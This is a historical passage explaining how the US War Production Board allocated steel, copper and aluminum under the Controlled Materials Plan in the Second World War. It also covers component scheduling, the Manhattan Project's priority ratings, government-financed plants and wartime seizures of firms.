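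The WPB therefore divided manufactured goods that contained controlled materials into two classes. Class B products were on a published list, and their makers applied to the WPB for metal. All the others were Class A products, and their makers received metal from their customers or a claimant agency. The letters did not rank goods by importance. The WPB's *Official CMP Class B Product List* (1942) includes gun turrets for aircraft, machine tools and ball bearings as well as bedsprings, lawn mowers and glue pots.

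A Class B manufacturer filled out a separate application for each class of product it made, measuring its output in the unit given on the list. Manufacturers reported most machinery by dollar value, aircraft bolts by weight and aircraft motors by number. Makers of coal pulverizers had to state how many pounds of a particular Pittsburgh coal their machines could grind in an hour. Under the plan as announced, the WPB branch for each industry received metal through the Office of Civilian Supply and divided it among the applicants.

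A shipyard's bill of materials did not include the steel and copper inside the motors it bought, because the motor manufacturer would apply for them. The yard still had to list the more significant Class B products, which made up Group I of the list, by name and quantity, and show how long before the ship's completion it needed them. It could leave out Group II products.

This separate route brought back part of the PRP. Class B manufacturers again applied to Washington, and WPB officials again decided how much metal each would get, without knowing exactly where every bearing would end up. This was more manageable than the PRP because it covered only part of industry and because each application went to officials who specialized in that product. But a motor maker that received metal still had to rely on priority ratings to decide whose motors to build first, and shortages of such components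 became a serious problem in 1943.

The boundary between the classes also depended on convenience. The WPB published three versions of the Class B list in seven weeks. For internal combustion engines and tracked tractors, the December version let an industry division and a claimant agree that the claimant would supply the metal for a specific program. By January 1945 the WPB had also designated some civilian Class A products for which a claimant could choose either route.

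### An example in round numbers

Suppose the mills can ship 10 million tons of carbon steel in a quarter, and the original seven claimants ask for 12.5 million. All the figures here are invented.

| Claimant agency | Request (million tons) | Allotment (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| War Department | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Navy Department | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Maritime Commission | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Aircraft Scheduling Unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
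| Office of Lend-Lease Administration | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Board of Economic Warfare | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Office of Civilian Supply | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **12.5** | **10.0** |

In this example, Eberstadt fully protects aircraft and mostly protects merchant ships, so the other claimants lose more than they would if he cut every request by a fifth. The Navy gets 2 million tons and has to decide which of its ships to delay.

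One of the Navy's yards plans to build 20 escort vessels. Its bill of materials lists 1,000 tons of carbon steel per ship, so it needs 20,000 tons. The Navy wants escorts urgently, so it absorbs most of the cut in its steel by reducing work on larger ships that would not be finished for years. It approves 18 escorts and allots the yard 18,000 tons. Because the Navy reduces the yard's schedule along with its steel, the yard does not start 20 hulls and then run short of steel for all of them.

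The yard uses 15,000 tons to order plates and beams from the mills and divides the other 3,000 among its subcontractors. One subcontractor builds the steel foundations for the deck guns, a Class A product that takes 20 tons per ship. This subcontractor receives 360 tons, orders 300 tons of plate and passes the remaining 60 to a forge that makes the rings. The yard, the foundation builder and the forge can all buy directly from mills, but everything they order comes out of the yard's 18,000 tons.

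The pump motors follow the other route. If each ship needs 40, the yard lists 720 motors on its bill, but not the steel to make them. The motor manufacturer gets that steel from the WPB, out of the 1.5 million tons that passed through the Office of Civilian Supply. The yard could therefore receive all its plate on time and still have to wait for motors.

If the foundation builder asks for 400 tons to be safe, the yard can grant the extra 40 tons only by taking them from its own hulls or from another subcontractor, so it has a reason to check the request. Under priority ratings it had no such reason, because a subcontractor's padding did not hurt the yard. But the yard still gained by exaggerating its needs to the Navy, and the Navy by exaggerating to the WPB, since any extra steel came out of someone else's share. The plan reduced the incentive to overclaim within each chain of contracts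 but did not remove it at the top, and claimants did overstate their needs in 1943.

The rules also let each claimant hand out up to 105 percent of its allotment each month, so the Navy in this example could distribute steel at a rate of 2.1 million tons a quarter. If all seven agencies did the same, firms would hold rights to 10.5 million tons when the mills expected to ship 10 million. The WPB said the excess was meant to push the mills to produce more. It may also have made up for firms that did not use their full allotments.

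Claimants could also commit metal for later quarters, which was essential for anything that took a year to build. They could allot 80 percent of the current quarter's amount for the next quarter, 60 percent for the one after that and 40 percent for each later one. If the Navy had 2 million tons in the current quarter, it could promise 1.6 million for the next, then 1.2 million, then 0.8 million. This let a shipyard plan ahead with some confidence, while leaving a growing share of future supply uncommitted in case the course of the war changed.

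### Steering the economy with three metals

*Full Tide of War* lists other points at which the WPB could have tried to control war production, including contracts, appropriations, financing, factory space, electric power, transportation and manpower. Eberstadt concentrated on materials, above all steel, copper and aluminum, because he expected that controlling them would let the WPB control almost everything else.

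The plan controlled steel, copper and aluminum because nearly every weapon, vehicle, machine and factory contained at least one of them. A company with enough steel for 100 trucks had no use for tires, glass or assembly workers for another 50. Limiting its steel therefore limited its demand for the rest, so officials did not have to calculate how much glass it should have. The limit also took effect early, because metal had to leave the mill long before a factory could assemble the finished product.

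Metal was also easier to police because most of it came from relatively few mills, which could refuse orders without an allotment number. Gropman cites Nelson's figure of 184,000 manufacturing firms in the country at the beginning of the war, far more than the WPB could have supervised individually.

The WPB left other materials under priority ratings or separate controls and kept the power to add them to the plan. It also used the bills of materials to collect information about many of them. A firm that needed 100 pounds of nickel silver castings, for instance, had to calculate from the alloy's specification, and report, that they contained 22 pounds of nickel and 26 pounds of zinc. Officials could therefore foresee a nickel shortage without having to allot nickel.

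The method's weakness was that the amount of metal in a product is a poor measure of how hard it is to make. A ball bearing contains little steel but requires much precise machining. When the country lacked the machines or skilled workers to make enough bearings, a balanced division of steel could not correct the shortage and might even hide it, since every shipyard and tank factory would appear to have what it needed. Allocating the three metals was a good way to steer production as long as metal was the scarcest input in most programs. That was broadly true in the autumn of 1942, when the WPB designed the plan, and less true a year later.

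### Who made the decisions

Under the PRP, the WPB decided how much of each metal about 30,000 plants would receive. Under the CMP, its Requirements Committee divided roughly 50 categories of metal among seven agencies, which meant setting fewer than 400 quantities a quarter even if every agency wanted some of every category. Washington had more work than this, because WPB officials also dealt with Class B manufacturers. But they no longer needed to know what the forge in the example was making or for whom, because the gun-foundation builder, which did know, decided how much steel the forge would get.

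The effects of a mistake were also narrower, since a miscalculation by the yard hurt its own ships and subcontractors, while a similar error in a central calculation could have affected plants throughout an industry. The WPB still had paperwork to handle, but much of the burden had moved to the agencies and to private firms, which now had to prepare bills of materials and keep accounts of metal as well as money. Gropman judges that the plan solved the problem of controlling what industry built and when, but took up many thousands of people's time.

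Passing allotments from firm to firm took time, a drawback the PRP did not have. The first timetable left six weeks between the Requirements Committee's decision on February 1 and the date by which firms should have placed their April orders. At one day per step, an allotment would have taken more than two months to reach the sixty-fourth subcontractor in the chain that the Army and Navy Munitions Board had traced.

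The WPB expected some of this trouble. During the second quarter of 1943, it let subcontractors far down the chain keep buying under the PRP if their allotments had not arrived in time, up to the amounts the PRP had authorized for the first quarter. To keep anyone from collecting twice, a company that received a CMP allotment had to cancel an equal amount of its PRP authorization. Mills filled CMP orders first. After July, the chains stayed short largely because of the Class B list, since a chain of allotments stopped wherever a manufacturer bought a Class B product. Firms could also buy small quantities from warehouses without an allotment number.

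The plan let the Army and Navy decide which of their contractors got metal, and let prime contractors decide the same for their subcontractors. Gropman observes that the WPB, the main civilian agency, handed most of the metal to the services to divide. But the services had less freedom than under the rating system, because the WPB set a limit on their total and kept accounts to prevent them from overdrawing it.

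This partly addressed Thomas Blaisdell's worries about overdrawn allotments and vague requests. The bills of materials gave the WPB something definite to examine. It could ask why a tank needed so many tons of steel, or why the Army wanted the steel in April, but it could not easily tell from a bill whether the Army needed that many tanks.

Eberstadt also delegated decisions within the WPB. A reorganization on November 11, 1942, gave each industry division the main responsibility for output in its field and for most dealings with its manufacturers. Each division got a requirements committee that included the main claimants, so that disputes over products such as pumps would not have to reach the top of the agency. The central staff units, which dealt with matters such as scrap and substitution, lost most of their operating duties and became advisers.

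### Civilian needs and the new claimants

The WPB's Office of Civilian Supply represented every producer not covered by another claimant. Its director was Leon Henderson, the price controller. The office prepared its requests with help from the WPB's industry branches. In the autumn of 1942 it was responsible for users ranging from railroads and power companies to makers of kitchenware.

Henderson told reporters on November 2 that refrigerators, radios, cars, housing and similar durable goods would get 1.5 percent of the steel and less than 1 percent of the copper over the next 18 months. Even these small shares included metal for houses that civilian agencies were building for war workers. The office's total allotment would not have shown how much metal civilians used, because it also included metal for Class B products, such as motors that went into warships.

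Civilian users gained a more secure claim to the metal they were allotted. Gropman emphasizes that all approved programs had an equal right to delivery once the Requirements Committee had divided the supply. A ton of steel allotted for plows had the same standing at the mill as a ton allotted for a destroyer. Military needs took precedence when the supply was divided, and officials then had to weigh plows against destroyers openly and in tons. The services considered some programs more urgent than others, and at times they pressed for special treatment of particular ones, such as landing craft. Civilian users also lacked this protection for parts such as motors and bearings, because military orders for them usually had higher ratings.

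Most of the original claimants served the war effort. The War Department, the Navy Department and the Aircraft Scheduling Unit, which acted for the air forces of both services, represented military demand. The Maritime Commission built merchant ships, while the Office of Lend-Lease Administration and the Board of Economic Warfare requested metal to send abroad. Only the Office of Civilian Supply mainly represented the home economy. Being outnumbered mattered less because the members did not vote, but one office could hardly argue equally well for railroads, farms, power stations and housing.

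By the summer of 1943 there were 14 claimants. The new ones were the National Housing Agency, the Petroleum Administration for War, the Department of Agriculture, the Office of Rubber Director, the Office of Defense Transportation, the Office of War Utilities Director and the WPB's Facilities Bureau, which dealt with construction. *Full Tide of War* counts 12. It may describe a later date, because it names the Foreign Economic Administration, which took over the work of both Lend-Lease and the Board of Economic Warfare in September 1943.

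Most of the additions represented industries that supported the war without making weapons. A railroad that needed rails no longer had to compete with a stove manufacturer for the same office's attention, because the Office of Defense Transportation could present its case. The Requirements Committee could also see more clearly what damage a cut would do, since an agency that knew the oil industry could explain why a refinery needed pipe. But each new claimant had its own programs to defend, and several, including the Office of Rubber Director and the Facilities Bureau, belonged to the WPB. The Board was therefore judging requests from its own staff alongside those of the Army and Navy.

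## Components, machine tools and the Manhattan Project's orders

The CMP allocated the metal, but priority ratings still governed the turbines, valves and motors made from it. A shipyard needed steel for the keel first, then the plates, then the main engines when workers could install them. If the turbines came late, the unfinished hull tied up steel that another program could have used. By the winter of 1942–43, according to *Full Tide of War*, components were scarcer than materials in many vital programs.

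An August article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) gives the example of valves, which both destroyer escorts and synthetic rubber plants needed. Even if each program planned its deliveries carefully, the two plans would still conflict at the factory that made the valves. Because manufacturers still filled equally rated orders by date, the Navy might receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the Army waited for parts it needed immediately.

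The buyers made the shortage worse. The armed services had underestimated how many components they would need, so manufacturers did not expand in time. Some claimants then asked for more parts or earlier delivery than they needed, partly to push the factories to produce more. Others ordered so late that manufacturers could not plan for the orders.

### Eberstadt and Wilson

The WPB had split responsibility for metal and for parts between Eberstadt and Charles Wilson, whom Nelson had made vice chairmen in the same week. Eberstadt allocated the metal and also ran most of the industry divisions. Wilson was supposed to review the services' production programs, deal directly with plant managers and control component makers' schedules.

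Wilson started more slowly than Eberstadt, who had the Army's support. The services controlled contracting, and Wilson had to win back authority over production from officers who resisted him. He and the services reached a compromise in December. Wilson could direct the scheduling of all the military programs to keep them from conflicting, with advice from the Production Executive Committee, which included representatives of the services. But he had to issue his instructions through the services' supply branches.

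Both men also needed the same industry divisions, which allotted metal to the makers of pumps or motors for Eberstadt and scheduled their deliveries for Wilson. Wilson reportedly complained that Eberstadt's aluminum came in sizes and shapes that manufacturers could not make into the required aircraft parts. On February 4, 1943, Nelson moved several divisions to Wilson, including those for shipbuilding, industrial equipment, tools and aluminum. Twelve days later, six weeks before the CMP took effect, Nelson asked for Eberstadt's resignation and put Wilson in charge of both materials and production. The Planning Committee came under Wilson the same day, according to minutes published by the Civilian Production Administration.

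Nelson argued that whoever ran the production lines also had to control the metal going into them. This was a good reason to put one man in charge, but not a reason to choose any particular man. *Full Tide of War* reports that military leaders were said to be trying to get rid of Nelson, and that people believed Eberstadt sympathized with them. Wilson had just received much of what he needed for scheduling, so this suspicion probably helps explain why Nelson acted again so soon.

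### General Scheduling Order M-293

Ten days after Eberstadt's dismissal, the WPB issued General Scheduling Order M-293, which the Federal Register (1943) listed under the title "Critical common components." The WPB had already scheduled a few scarce products, such as compressors and the jewel bearings used in instruments. The new order extended scheduling to a long list of parts and sorted them into three classes.

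| Class | Manufacturer's duties | Control over buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Undesignated (least scarce) | Report capacity and orders received, filled, shipped, canceled and scheduled | None beyond the ordinary rules |
| X | Make the same reports, submit delivery schedules and deliver only as the WPB approved | The WPB could change their delivery dates |
| Y (scarcest) | Accept any order the WPB had authorized, if the buyer met the regular price and terms | They needed WPB approval to place an order, and the WPB could choose the plant |

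Each month, officials compared planned output with demand. If demand was much too high, they asked the claimants to jointly reduce it early enough to avoid disrupting the factories. They also checked individual orders for delivery dates that were too early.

For example, suppose a plant can make 100 large valves in June, but escort builders want 80 and rubber plants want 60. Giving it enough steel for 140 valves would not help. But officials might find that 20 of the escort valves are for hulls that will not be ready until August, and that a competitor has idle machines that could make 20 of the rubber plants' valves. They could postpone the first 20 and move the other 20 to the competitor, leaving the plant with 100 to make.

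The War Production Board (WPB) could then freeze the schedule, so that only it could change the order of work. A buyer could no longer get ahead by obtaining a higher rating or by sending an expediter, an agent who pressed the factory for faster delivery. This protected production, because every sudden change of plan reduced a factory's output. According to the WPB's report for 1944, moving orders between competitors also let each manufacturer specialize, because officials could send difficult orders to the plants that had shown they could fill them and give the easier work to others.

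Freezing a schedule could also lock in waste. The Naval Institute article warned that this would happen if a builder scheduled steel where wood would do. It added that production managers liked to have plenty of stock on hand and would tend to schedule deliveries accordingly. Scheduling therefore depended on how well officials knew what each part was for and when its buyer really needed it.

### The Component Scheduling Plan and its paperwork

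Under M-293, officials could compare all the makers of a valve but often could not tell which ship a particular valve would go into. On June 1, 1943, the WPB introduced the Component Scheduling Plan to supply this information for a limited number of programs, including ships, tanks and rubber plants. The prime contractor told its subcontractors which finished product each order was for and when it needed the parts. The subcontractors passed the information to their own suppliers, and so on down the chain, much as firms passed down allotments of metal. The WPB could then check whether the quantities and dates made sense before freezing the schedule.

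The plan was voluntary at first. In September 1943 the WPB put the plan's components into a fourth class, Z, and required firms to fill out the forms when a claimant agency told them to. The WPB dropped the class in February 1944 and simplified the procedure, because the time-consuming paperwork had made the system unworkable. Such information could also go out of date quickly. In 1944 the schedules for individual aircraft models changed more than 200 times, on top of the regular quarterly revisions, and each change meant adjusting the schedules for components.

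Cutting the paperwork may have contributed to the growing confusion in the supply of castings and forgings during 1944. The WPB blamed the lack of a system for connecting a foundry's orders with finished products, the kind of information the Component Scheduling Plan had tried to collect. In November the WPB put one office in charge of iron and steel castings and forgings. The Army's Ordnance Department agreed to have its contractors label their orders for critical programs, while the Navy's Bureau of Ships sent people into engine-parts plants to trace the orders to the foundries. By the end of the year, the forging industry as a whole was no longer holding up critical programs.

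The evidence suggests that by 1944 scheduling had made component shortages fewer and easier to locate, so the WPB could concentrate on the worst ones. The WPB claimed in its report for 1944 that no major program had been unduly delayed by a lack of materials or components since scheduling began in February 1943. That seems too generous, because the same report describes component shortages that plagued the WPB for at least half of 1943 and shortages of engine parts and forgings in 1944. The WPB kept shortening the list of scheduled products during 1944 because detailed scheduling was so complicated.

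### Machine tools

Machine tools are powered machines, such as lathes and grinders, that cut or shape metal. They were especially important because manufacturers needed them to expand production of almost everything else, including more machine tools. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that developed the atomic bomb, described the controls on machine tools in a history of its purchasing.

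The armed forces got 75 percent of all new machine tools. The Army and Navy Munitions Board set a quota for each program, which, unlike a priority rating, limited how many tools the program could claim. The Board also ranked the programs by number in a published list, and a program's place on this list was its urgency standing. Officials used an order's priority rating and urgency standing together to set the toolmaker's schedule, which they then froze.

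The WPB also checked whether buyers needed new tools at all. Directive 23, issued in June 1943, generally required the WPB to investigate and approve purchases of machine tools and other capital equipment before the buyer could use a military rating. These rules were difficult for the Manhattan Project, which kept changing its designs and could not tell anyone what it was building.

### An ordinary rating for a secret project

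The Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan District in August 1942. Although Congress made fissile material government property in 1946, the district's contractors bought most of their new equipment during the war from private manufacturers, under the same controls as other war builders. Shipments to Tennessee alone filled more than 55,000 railroad cars.

President Roosevelt wanted the Manhattan Project to have priority over every other war program. Yet its first rating, in July 1942, was AA-3, the same rating as other war construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programs such as landing craft, aircraft and synthetic rubber, and did not allow construction projects to use them. The ordinary rating also kept suppliers and officials from noticing that the project was special.

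Officials knew that AA-3 would sometimes be too low. On September 26, 1942, the district received authority to assign AAA, the highest rating, to individual items that it could not otherwise get in time. The Joint Chiefs' rule barred it from using AA-1 or AA-2, so it had to choose between a rating that was often too weak and one that overrode almost everyone else's orders.

In early 1943, the Manhattan District was negotiating with General Electric for about $5 million of equipment. More than 80 percent of the orders at the five plants involved already had AA-1 ratings, and General Electric could not even schedule an AA-3 order. The district had to use the higher AAA rating for much of the equipment. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote on February 7 that AA-1 would have been enough for many of the larger orders and would have done less harm to other programs. He expected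 at least $20 million of similar orders over the next three or four months. On February 12, the Army's supply headquarters let the district use AA-1 and AA-2X as well, on condition that it always chose the lowest rating that would work.

The district's general rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 in July 1944. These increases probably gave it little advantage over other construction projects, which received them too. The district still depended on AAA ratings for its most difficult purchases and issued more than $77 million of AAA certificates between October 1942 and March 1946. From October 1944 through February 1945, it accounted for about $9 million of the $22 million of AAA ratings issued for all programs.

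### Silver, surplus metal and used tools

A higher priority rating could not increase the supply of copper. The Manhattan District needed huge quantities for the coils of the electromagnets that separated uranium in Tennessee, and buying it would have seriously interfered with the production of artillery shells. The district borrowed silver from the Treasury instead. The first estimate was about 6,000 tons, but the plant grew and the total reached about 14,700. A few other war plants had borrowed small amounts of silver. The War Department had to promise to guard the metal at all times.

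The district used the CMP for steel, copper and aluminum like other builders, but it could not forecast its needs well. Its engineers were often designing, ordering and building parts of the same plant at once, and a design change could alter the metal required mid-quarter. The district frequently asked for emergency allotments of one metal and returned a surplus of another at the end of the quarter. It always got what it needed, but other programs could not use the surplus in the meantime. In May 1944 the WPB simplified the rules by giving construction projects blanket allotments without detailed accounts.

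In March 1943 the district received the highest urgency standing for machine tools, listed as "No. 1 – Miscellaneous." New tools were often still slow to arrive because the toolmakers' schedules were frozen, so the district searched for used ones. It eventually acquired about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones. According to its history, it obtained at least a dozen used tools for every new one it asked the WPB to speed up.

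In early 1944, the Los Alamos laboratory needed 70 machine tools almost immediately. Manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months, and taking tools from other buyers would have hurt those buyers' programs. The district's officers learned that the Navy was canceling aircraft contracts at the Brewster Aeronautical plant on Long Island, which had hundreds of tools. They stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the ones they wanted. They kept Army trucks waiting while they negotiated with the Navy and other claimants, and they got all 70 tools for Los Alamos.

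### Explaining the need afterwards

The WPB normally wanted a detailed justification before it granted an AAA rating. The district could not give one without revealing secrets, so the WPB let the district's liaison officer in Washington issue the certificates on his own authority. No other program had this power. The officer had to report each use to the WPB and the Army's supply headquarters within 24 hours, with a reasonable statement of the facts, and officials checked his reports as they would ordinary requests. When a contract was classified, the certificate gave the delivery date and the word "Special" in place of a description of the goods.

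In June 1943 the WPB also exempted the district from Directive 23. The district's officers could then assign priority ratings to machine tools and capital equipment bought for the government without a prior investigation. A contractor that would own the equipment still needed WPB approval for a certificate covering more than $500.

Secrecy sometimes left the project less protected than well-known programs. In January 1944, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson complained to Nelson that publicity for landing craft and high-octane gasoline was beginning to slow the project's work. In the severe winter of 1944–45, the WPB ranked factories to decide which would lose their natural gas first. Officials had concealed the Manhattan District's connection to its suppliers, so several important ones, including Corning Glass Works and the valve maker Duriron, were in the wrong class. The district had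 to arrange immediate inspections to get them reclassified.

The special powers also encouraged the main contractors and scientists, who knew they were working on the country's top project, to expect someone to get them whatever they wanted. This expectation, and the rush to do research, construction and production at the same time, led to a great many last-minute orders, nearly all of which needed special treatment. The WPB and the Army's supply headquarters complained repeatedly about the disruption. The district responded by telling its field officers to order earlier and by screening their requests before passing them on. The WPB was less able to screen the requests itself because it often did not know what the orders were for.

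### Liaison officers and directives

An AAA rating could not get an order into a frozen production schedule. The Manhattan District needed a WPB directive to do that, and it benefited from more of these than any other program in the war. The WPB's steel division issued about 1,200 directives to mills and foundries solely for the project. More than a thousand others went through the Special Ratings Division, which usually approved the district's requests within hours. The district had opened an office next door to the division in April 1943. From May 1944, if Groves or his liaison officer declared a request an emergency, the Army's representatives at the WPB had to try to get it approved within 24 hours and, if that failed, appeal at once to a higher authority.

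Much of the work took place in the factories. When a manufacturer received an order, the district's staff asked whether it could deliver on time. If it could not, they found out whose orders were causing the delay and whether another plant could help. They looked for workers, hurried suppliers and arranged air freight. They once assembled 80,000 pounds of stainless steel by buying two, three or four pieces at a time from warehouses around the country.

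Someone also had to set priorities among the district's own orders. In the spring of 1944, Thordarson Electric, a transformer maker in Chicago, had more than 100 district orders rated AAA, the highest rating. Each contractor and local Army officer insisted that his job was the most important in the war. The WPB's radio and radar division, to which the company reported, knew nothing about the ratings because it had not issued them. AAA no longer helped to rank orders within a single project, just as A-1 had once stopped being useful for the whole military program. The district eventually scheduled nearly all of the plant's output for about a year. At Leeds and Northrup in Philadelphia, one of the company's own senior officials received a security clearance and handled the scheduling.

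Patterson told Nelson that the project's needs had not been large enough to interfere seriously with other important programs. That may have been true of its total demand, but he was asking for continued preference and had reason to play down the disruption. The effects on particular industries could be severe. Later in 1944 the district reserved about 95 percent of Duriron's capacity for machining alloy steel, which brought the district into conflict with makers of aviation gasoline and tire cord. Its orders for metal bellows occupied the entire industry.

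The Hawley plant in Wisconsin showed the limits of all these powers. The government owned the plant, and the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers ran it, making blowers for the district's gas-diffusion works in Tennessee. Production was far behind. In the spring of 1944 the WPB froze the schedule, and the district assigned AAA ratings to $2.5 million of blowers. By July the plant was clearly still going to miss its dates, so the WPB issued an overriding directive, but output remained too low. Officials meeting in Milwaukee later that month concluded that the plant needed about 300 more machinists. On August 4 the WPB issued another directive to move them from the company's main works, where they had been making equipment for other customers.

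## Plants, stockpiles and firms that the government did own

The government owned many factories like the Hawley plant, and private companies ran most of them. The CMP transferred no property, but alongside it federal agencies paid for most of the country's new industrial plant, bought up scarce commodities and took temporary possession of dozens of private firms.

The War Production Board reported that federal agencies financed about two-thirds of new facilities in 1942 and 1943, and a little over a third in 1944, when the building program was nearly complete. Spending on new facilities reached $21.8 billion in 1942. By the end of the war the government owned nearly a quarter of the country's industrial plant by value, according to Dodge and Sitaraman's *Public Factories* (2026), which draws on the historian Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation*.

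### The Defense Plant Corporation

Fear of a postwar glut and difficulty getting loans both kept manufacturers from building war plants at their own expense. Hans Klagsbrunn, an official who helped draft the law on financing these plants, described a circle in which a manufacturer needed orders to get a loan, a factory to get orders, and a loan to build the factory.

The government first tried to get plants built with private financing. Firms could write off an approved plant against tax over five years, but Bossie and Mason (2020), in *The Public Role in Economic Transformation*, judge that this mostly rewarded safe investments that companies would probably have made anyway. Under a second scheme, which few firms used, a firm raised the money and built the plant, and the government repaid the cost in 60 monthly installments. Payments began only once the plant was complete, so the firm and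 its bank carried the risk until then.

Negotiations with Wright Aeronautical, which had an order for 12,000 aircraft engines and not enough room to build them, produced a better arrangement. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lender dating from the Depression, offered to lend Wright the money for a plant and recover the loan from the price of each engine. Wright would be left with the debt if the orders stopped, but if they continued, the government would in effect repay its own loan and Wright would own a plant it had not paid for. Clifford Durr, an RFC lawyer, argued that the government should own what it paid for. Ownership would also let it limit war profits, choose the location and keep the plant after the war. The government owned the plant and leased it to Wright for a dollar a year.

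The RFC created the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) on August 22, 1940, to build and own such plants. Another agency, most often the War Department or the WPB, asked for the capacity. The DPC paid for the land, building and machinery and kept title. A private company leased the plant, typically at a nominal rent, and ran it to fill its war contracts. A full commercial rent would have achieved little, since the company could have added it to the price it charged the government. Officials now call this type of plant government-owned, contractor-operated.

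The agency that requested a plant shared the cost in about 70 percent of cases, according to *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1946), by the RFC's chairman, Charles Henderson. The agency refunded a fixed part of the cost at once and promised the rest if Congress provided the money. At the end of 1945 the agencies still owed about $2 billion.

Private companies ran the synthetic rubber plants and the Geneva steel works in Utah without leases, and the RFC took the profit or loss. U.S. Steel charged no fee for running Geneva.

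### Aluminum, rubber and aircraft

Between mid-1940 and the end of 1945, the RFC and its subsidiaries authorized $9.8 billion for war facilities, about half of all federal financing of new manufacturing plant. The DPC authorized $9 billion of that $9.8 billion. The table combines Henderson's figures for four industries with output figures from the WPB and, for aircraft, from Dodge and Sitaraman. The agencies spent less than they authorized; the rubber plants, for example, cost about $700 million.

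| Industry | Total authorized | Part authorized for DPC-owned plant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, engines and parts | $3.25 billion | $3.21 billion | More than 300,000 military planes during the war |
| Aluminum and magnesium | $1.35 billion | $1.29 billion | Aluminum up about sixfold from 1939 to the end of 1943 |
| Steel and pig iron | $1.26 billion | $1.15 billion | Steel ingots up about a third from 1940 to 1944 |
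| Synthetic rubber | $1.06 billion | $1.06 billion | 8,000 tons in 1941, 753,000 tons in 1944 |

The federal government did not always own what it financed. The RFC group authorized $652 million for aviation gasoline plants, but about half of that was loans and advances to private companies.

In 1941 the RFC provided $250 million for aluminum plants that Alcoa, Reynolds and Bohn would operate, according to Time's *More Aluminum*. Alcoa had nearly monopolized the industry, and everyone involved had badly underestimated demand. By late 1943 the country was making more aluminum than the aircraft program could use. About half of the ingot capacity closed during 1944, and the WPB's policy was to make the cuts at government-owned plants until the private ones could return to civilian work. The government therefore bore much of the cost of the surplus capacity that private investors had feared.

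Synthetic rubber was an even less attractive private investment, because cheap natural rubber had kept the industry tiny before the war and might do so again afterwards. When Japan captured almost all of the American supply of natural rubber, the DPC built 51 synthetic rubber plants with a combined capacity of 845,000 tons a year.

The DPC paid for factories that made aircraft parts and engines, as well as for aircraft assembly plants. One of its largest projects was the Dodge-Chicago plant, which covered 6.3 million square feet. The plant turned raw steel and aluminum into 18,000 engines for B-29 bombers, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

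Bossie and Mason find that the government played a larger role in industries where wartime production differed more from what they had done before. The government paid for essentially all of the rubber industry and most of the new aircraft plant, while existing steel companies carried out most of the expansion in steel. Henderson seems to disagree about steel, crediting RFC projects with three-quarters of the expansion in steel, pig iron, aircraft and machine tools. But his figure covers the whole group, and aircraft took far more of the money than steel did. The RFC also installed equipment inside privately owned plants, which could count as either public or private expansion.

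### Selling the plants

Officials disagreed about what to do with the plants after the war. Durr wanted to keep some as "yardsticks" for judging private contractors. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, proposed putting the plants into public holding companies and giving the shares to returning servicemen. Industry leaders wanted the government to sell the plants. UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* describes Wilson's finding that business also campaigned to promote its own contribution to the war effort and dismiss the public sector's.

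Many of the companies running the plants already had the right to buy them, because DPC officials who opposed permanent state ownership had written that right into the leases. The Surplus Property Act of 1944 gave the government aims that were hard to reconcile, including getting fair value, discouraging monopoly and helping small business. In May 1946 U.S. Steel, already the country's largest steelmaker, bought the Geneva works for less than a quarter of the $200 million it had cost.

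Sales took years. By September 1947 the RFC had handed over about $4.6 billion of industrial property for disposal, and the government had sold about a third of it. The government eventually recovered 35 percent of what the DPC's plants had cost, according to Dodge and Sitaraman. It kept most of the synthetic rubber plants until the mid-1950s, then sold them at a small profit.

The low overall recovery suggests that private owners had been right to worry about losses, although the government made those losses larger by putting so many plants on the market as military demand collapsed. The plants were not necessarily a bad purchase, since the government had wanted them for the war.

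### Stockpiles and guaranteed purchases

The RFC founded the Rubber Reserve Company and the Metals Reserve Company on June 28, 1940, well before the WPB existed. In 1941 Congress gave the RFC broad authority to produce, buy, hold and sell strategic materials.

A government buyer could increase supply in ways that an allotment could not, for example by investing abroad, where the WPB's orders had no force. Metals Reserve authorized $130 million in loans and advances for developing mines, all but $5 million of it outside the continental United States. The RFC also built a smelter at Texas City for South American tin ore. Before the war the United States had never produced even 1 percent of the tin it needed.

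Metals Reserve also paid the premiums for extra copper, and similar ones for lead and zinc. Together these cost $64 million in 1943 and nearly $82 million in 1944. By then mining costs had risen, and the premiums were mainly keeping output from falling.

Stockpiles let manufacturers use more of a metal than the country produced and imported. The government's lead stock fell from 265,000 tons in April 1943 to 90,000 at the end of 1944, about a month's supply. Stocks of natural rubber remained important even after the synthetic plants opened, because manufacturers could not make large truck tires without some natural rubber.

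The government could usually get machine tools built just by promising to buy them. The makers were mostly small firms that remembered how abruptly the military had canceled orders after the First World War. The DPC ordered about $1.9 billion of tools before the eventual users were known and advanced 30 percent of the price. When a toolmaker found another buyer, it returned the advance and the DPC's order lapsed. Bossie and Mason report that only $23 million of tools ended up in storage, and that the DPC later sold most of those. The guarantee cost the government very little, partly because war contractors wanted nearly every tool.

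### Seizures of firms

The government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times during the war, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). These seizures were separate from the WPB's requisitions of goods. Union leaders and employers had agreed to let the National War Labor Board settle disputes, but the board could not enforce its decisions. The president could, by seizing the firm. Congress restated that power in the Smith-Connally Act of June 1943, passed in response to a wave of strikes (The National WWII Museum, *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*).

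The first seizures were meant to restart production. But in August 1942 the Army took over a shell plant that was running normally, owned by S. A. Woods, a Boston machinery company. The company had rejected the Labor Board's terms for a union contract, and officials feared a strike if they let the refusal stand. In November 1943 the Army even took over tanneries near Salem, Massachusetts, that processed leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. Strikers there had defied the Labor Board, and the government wanted to protect its authority.

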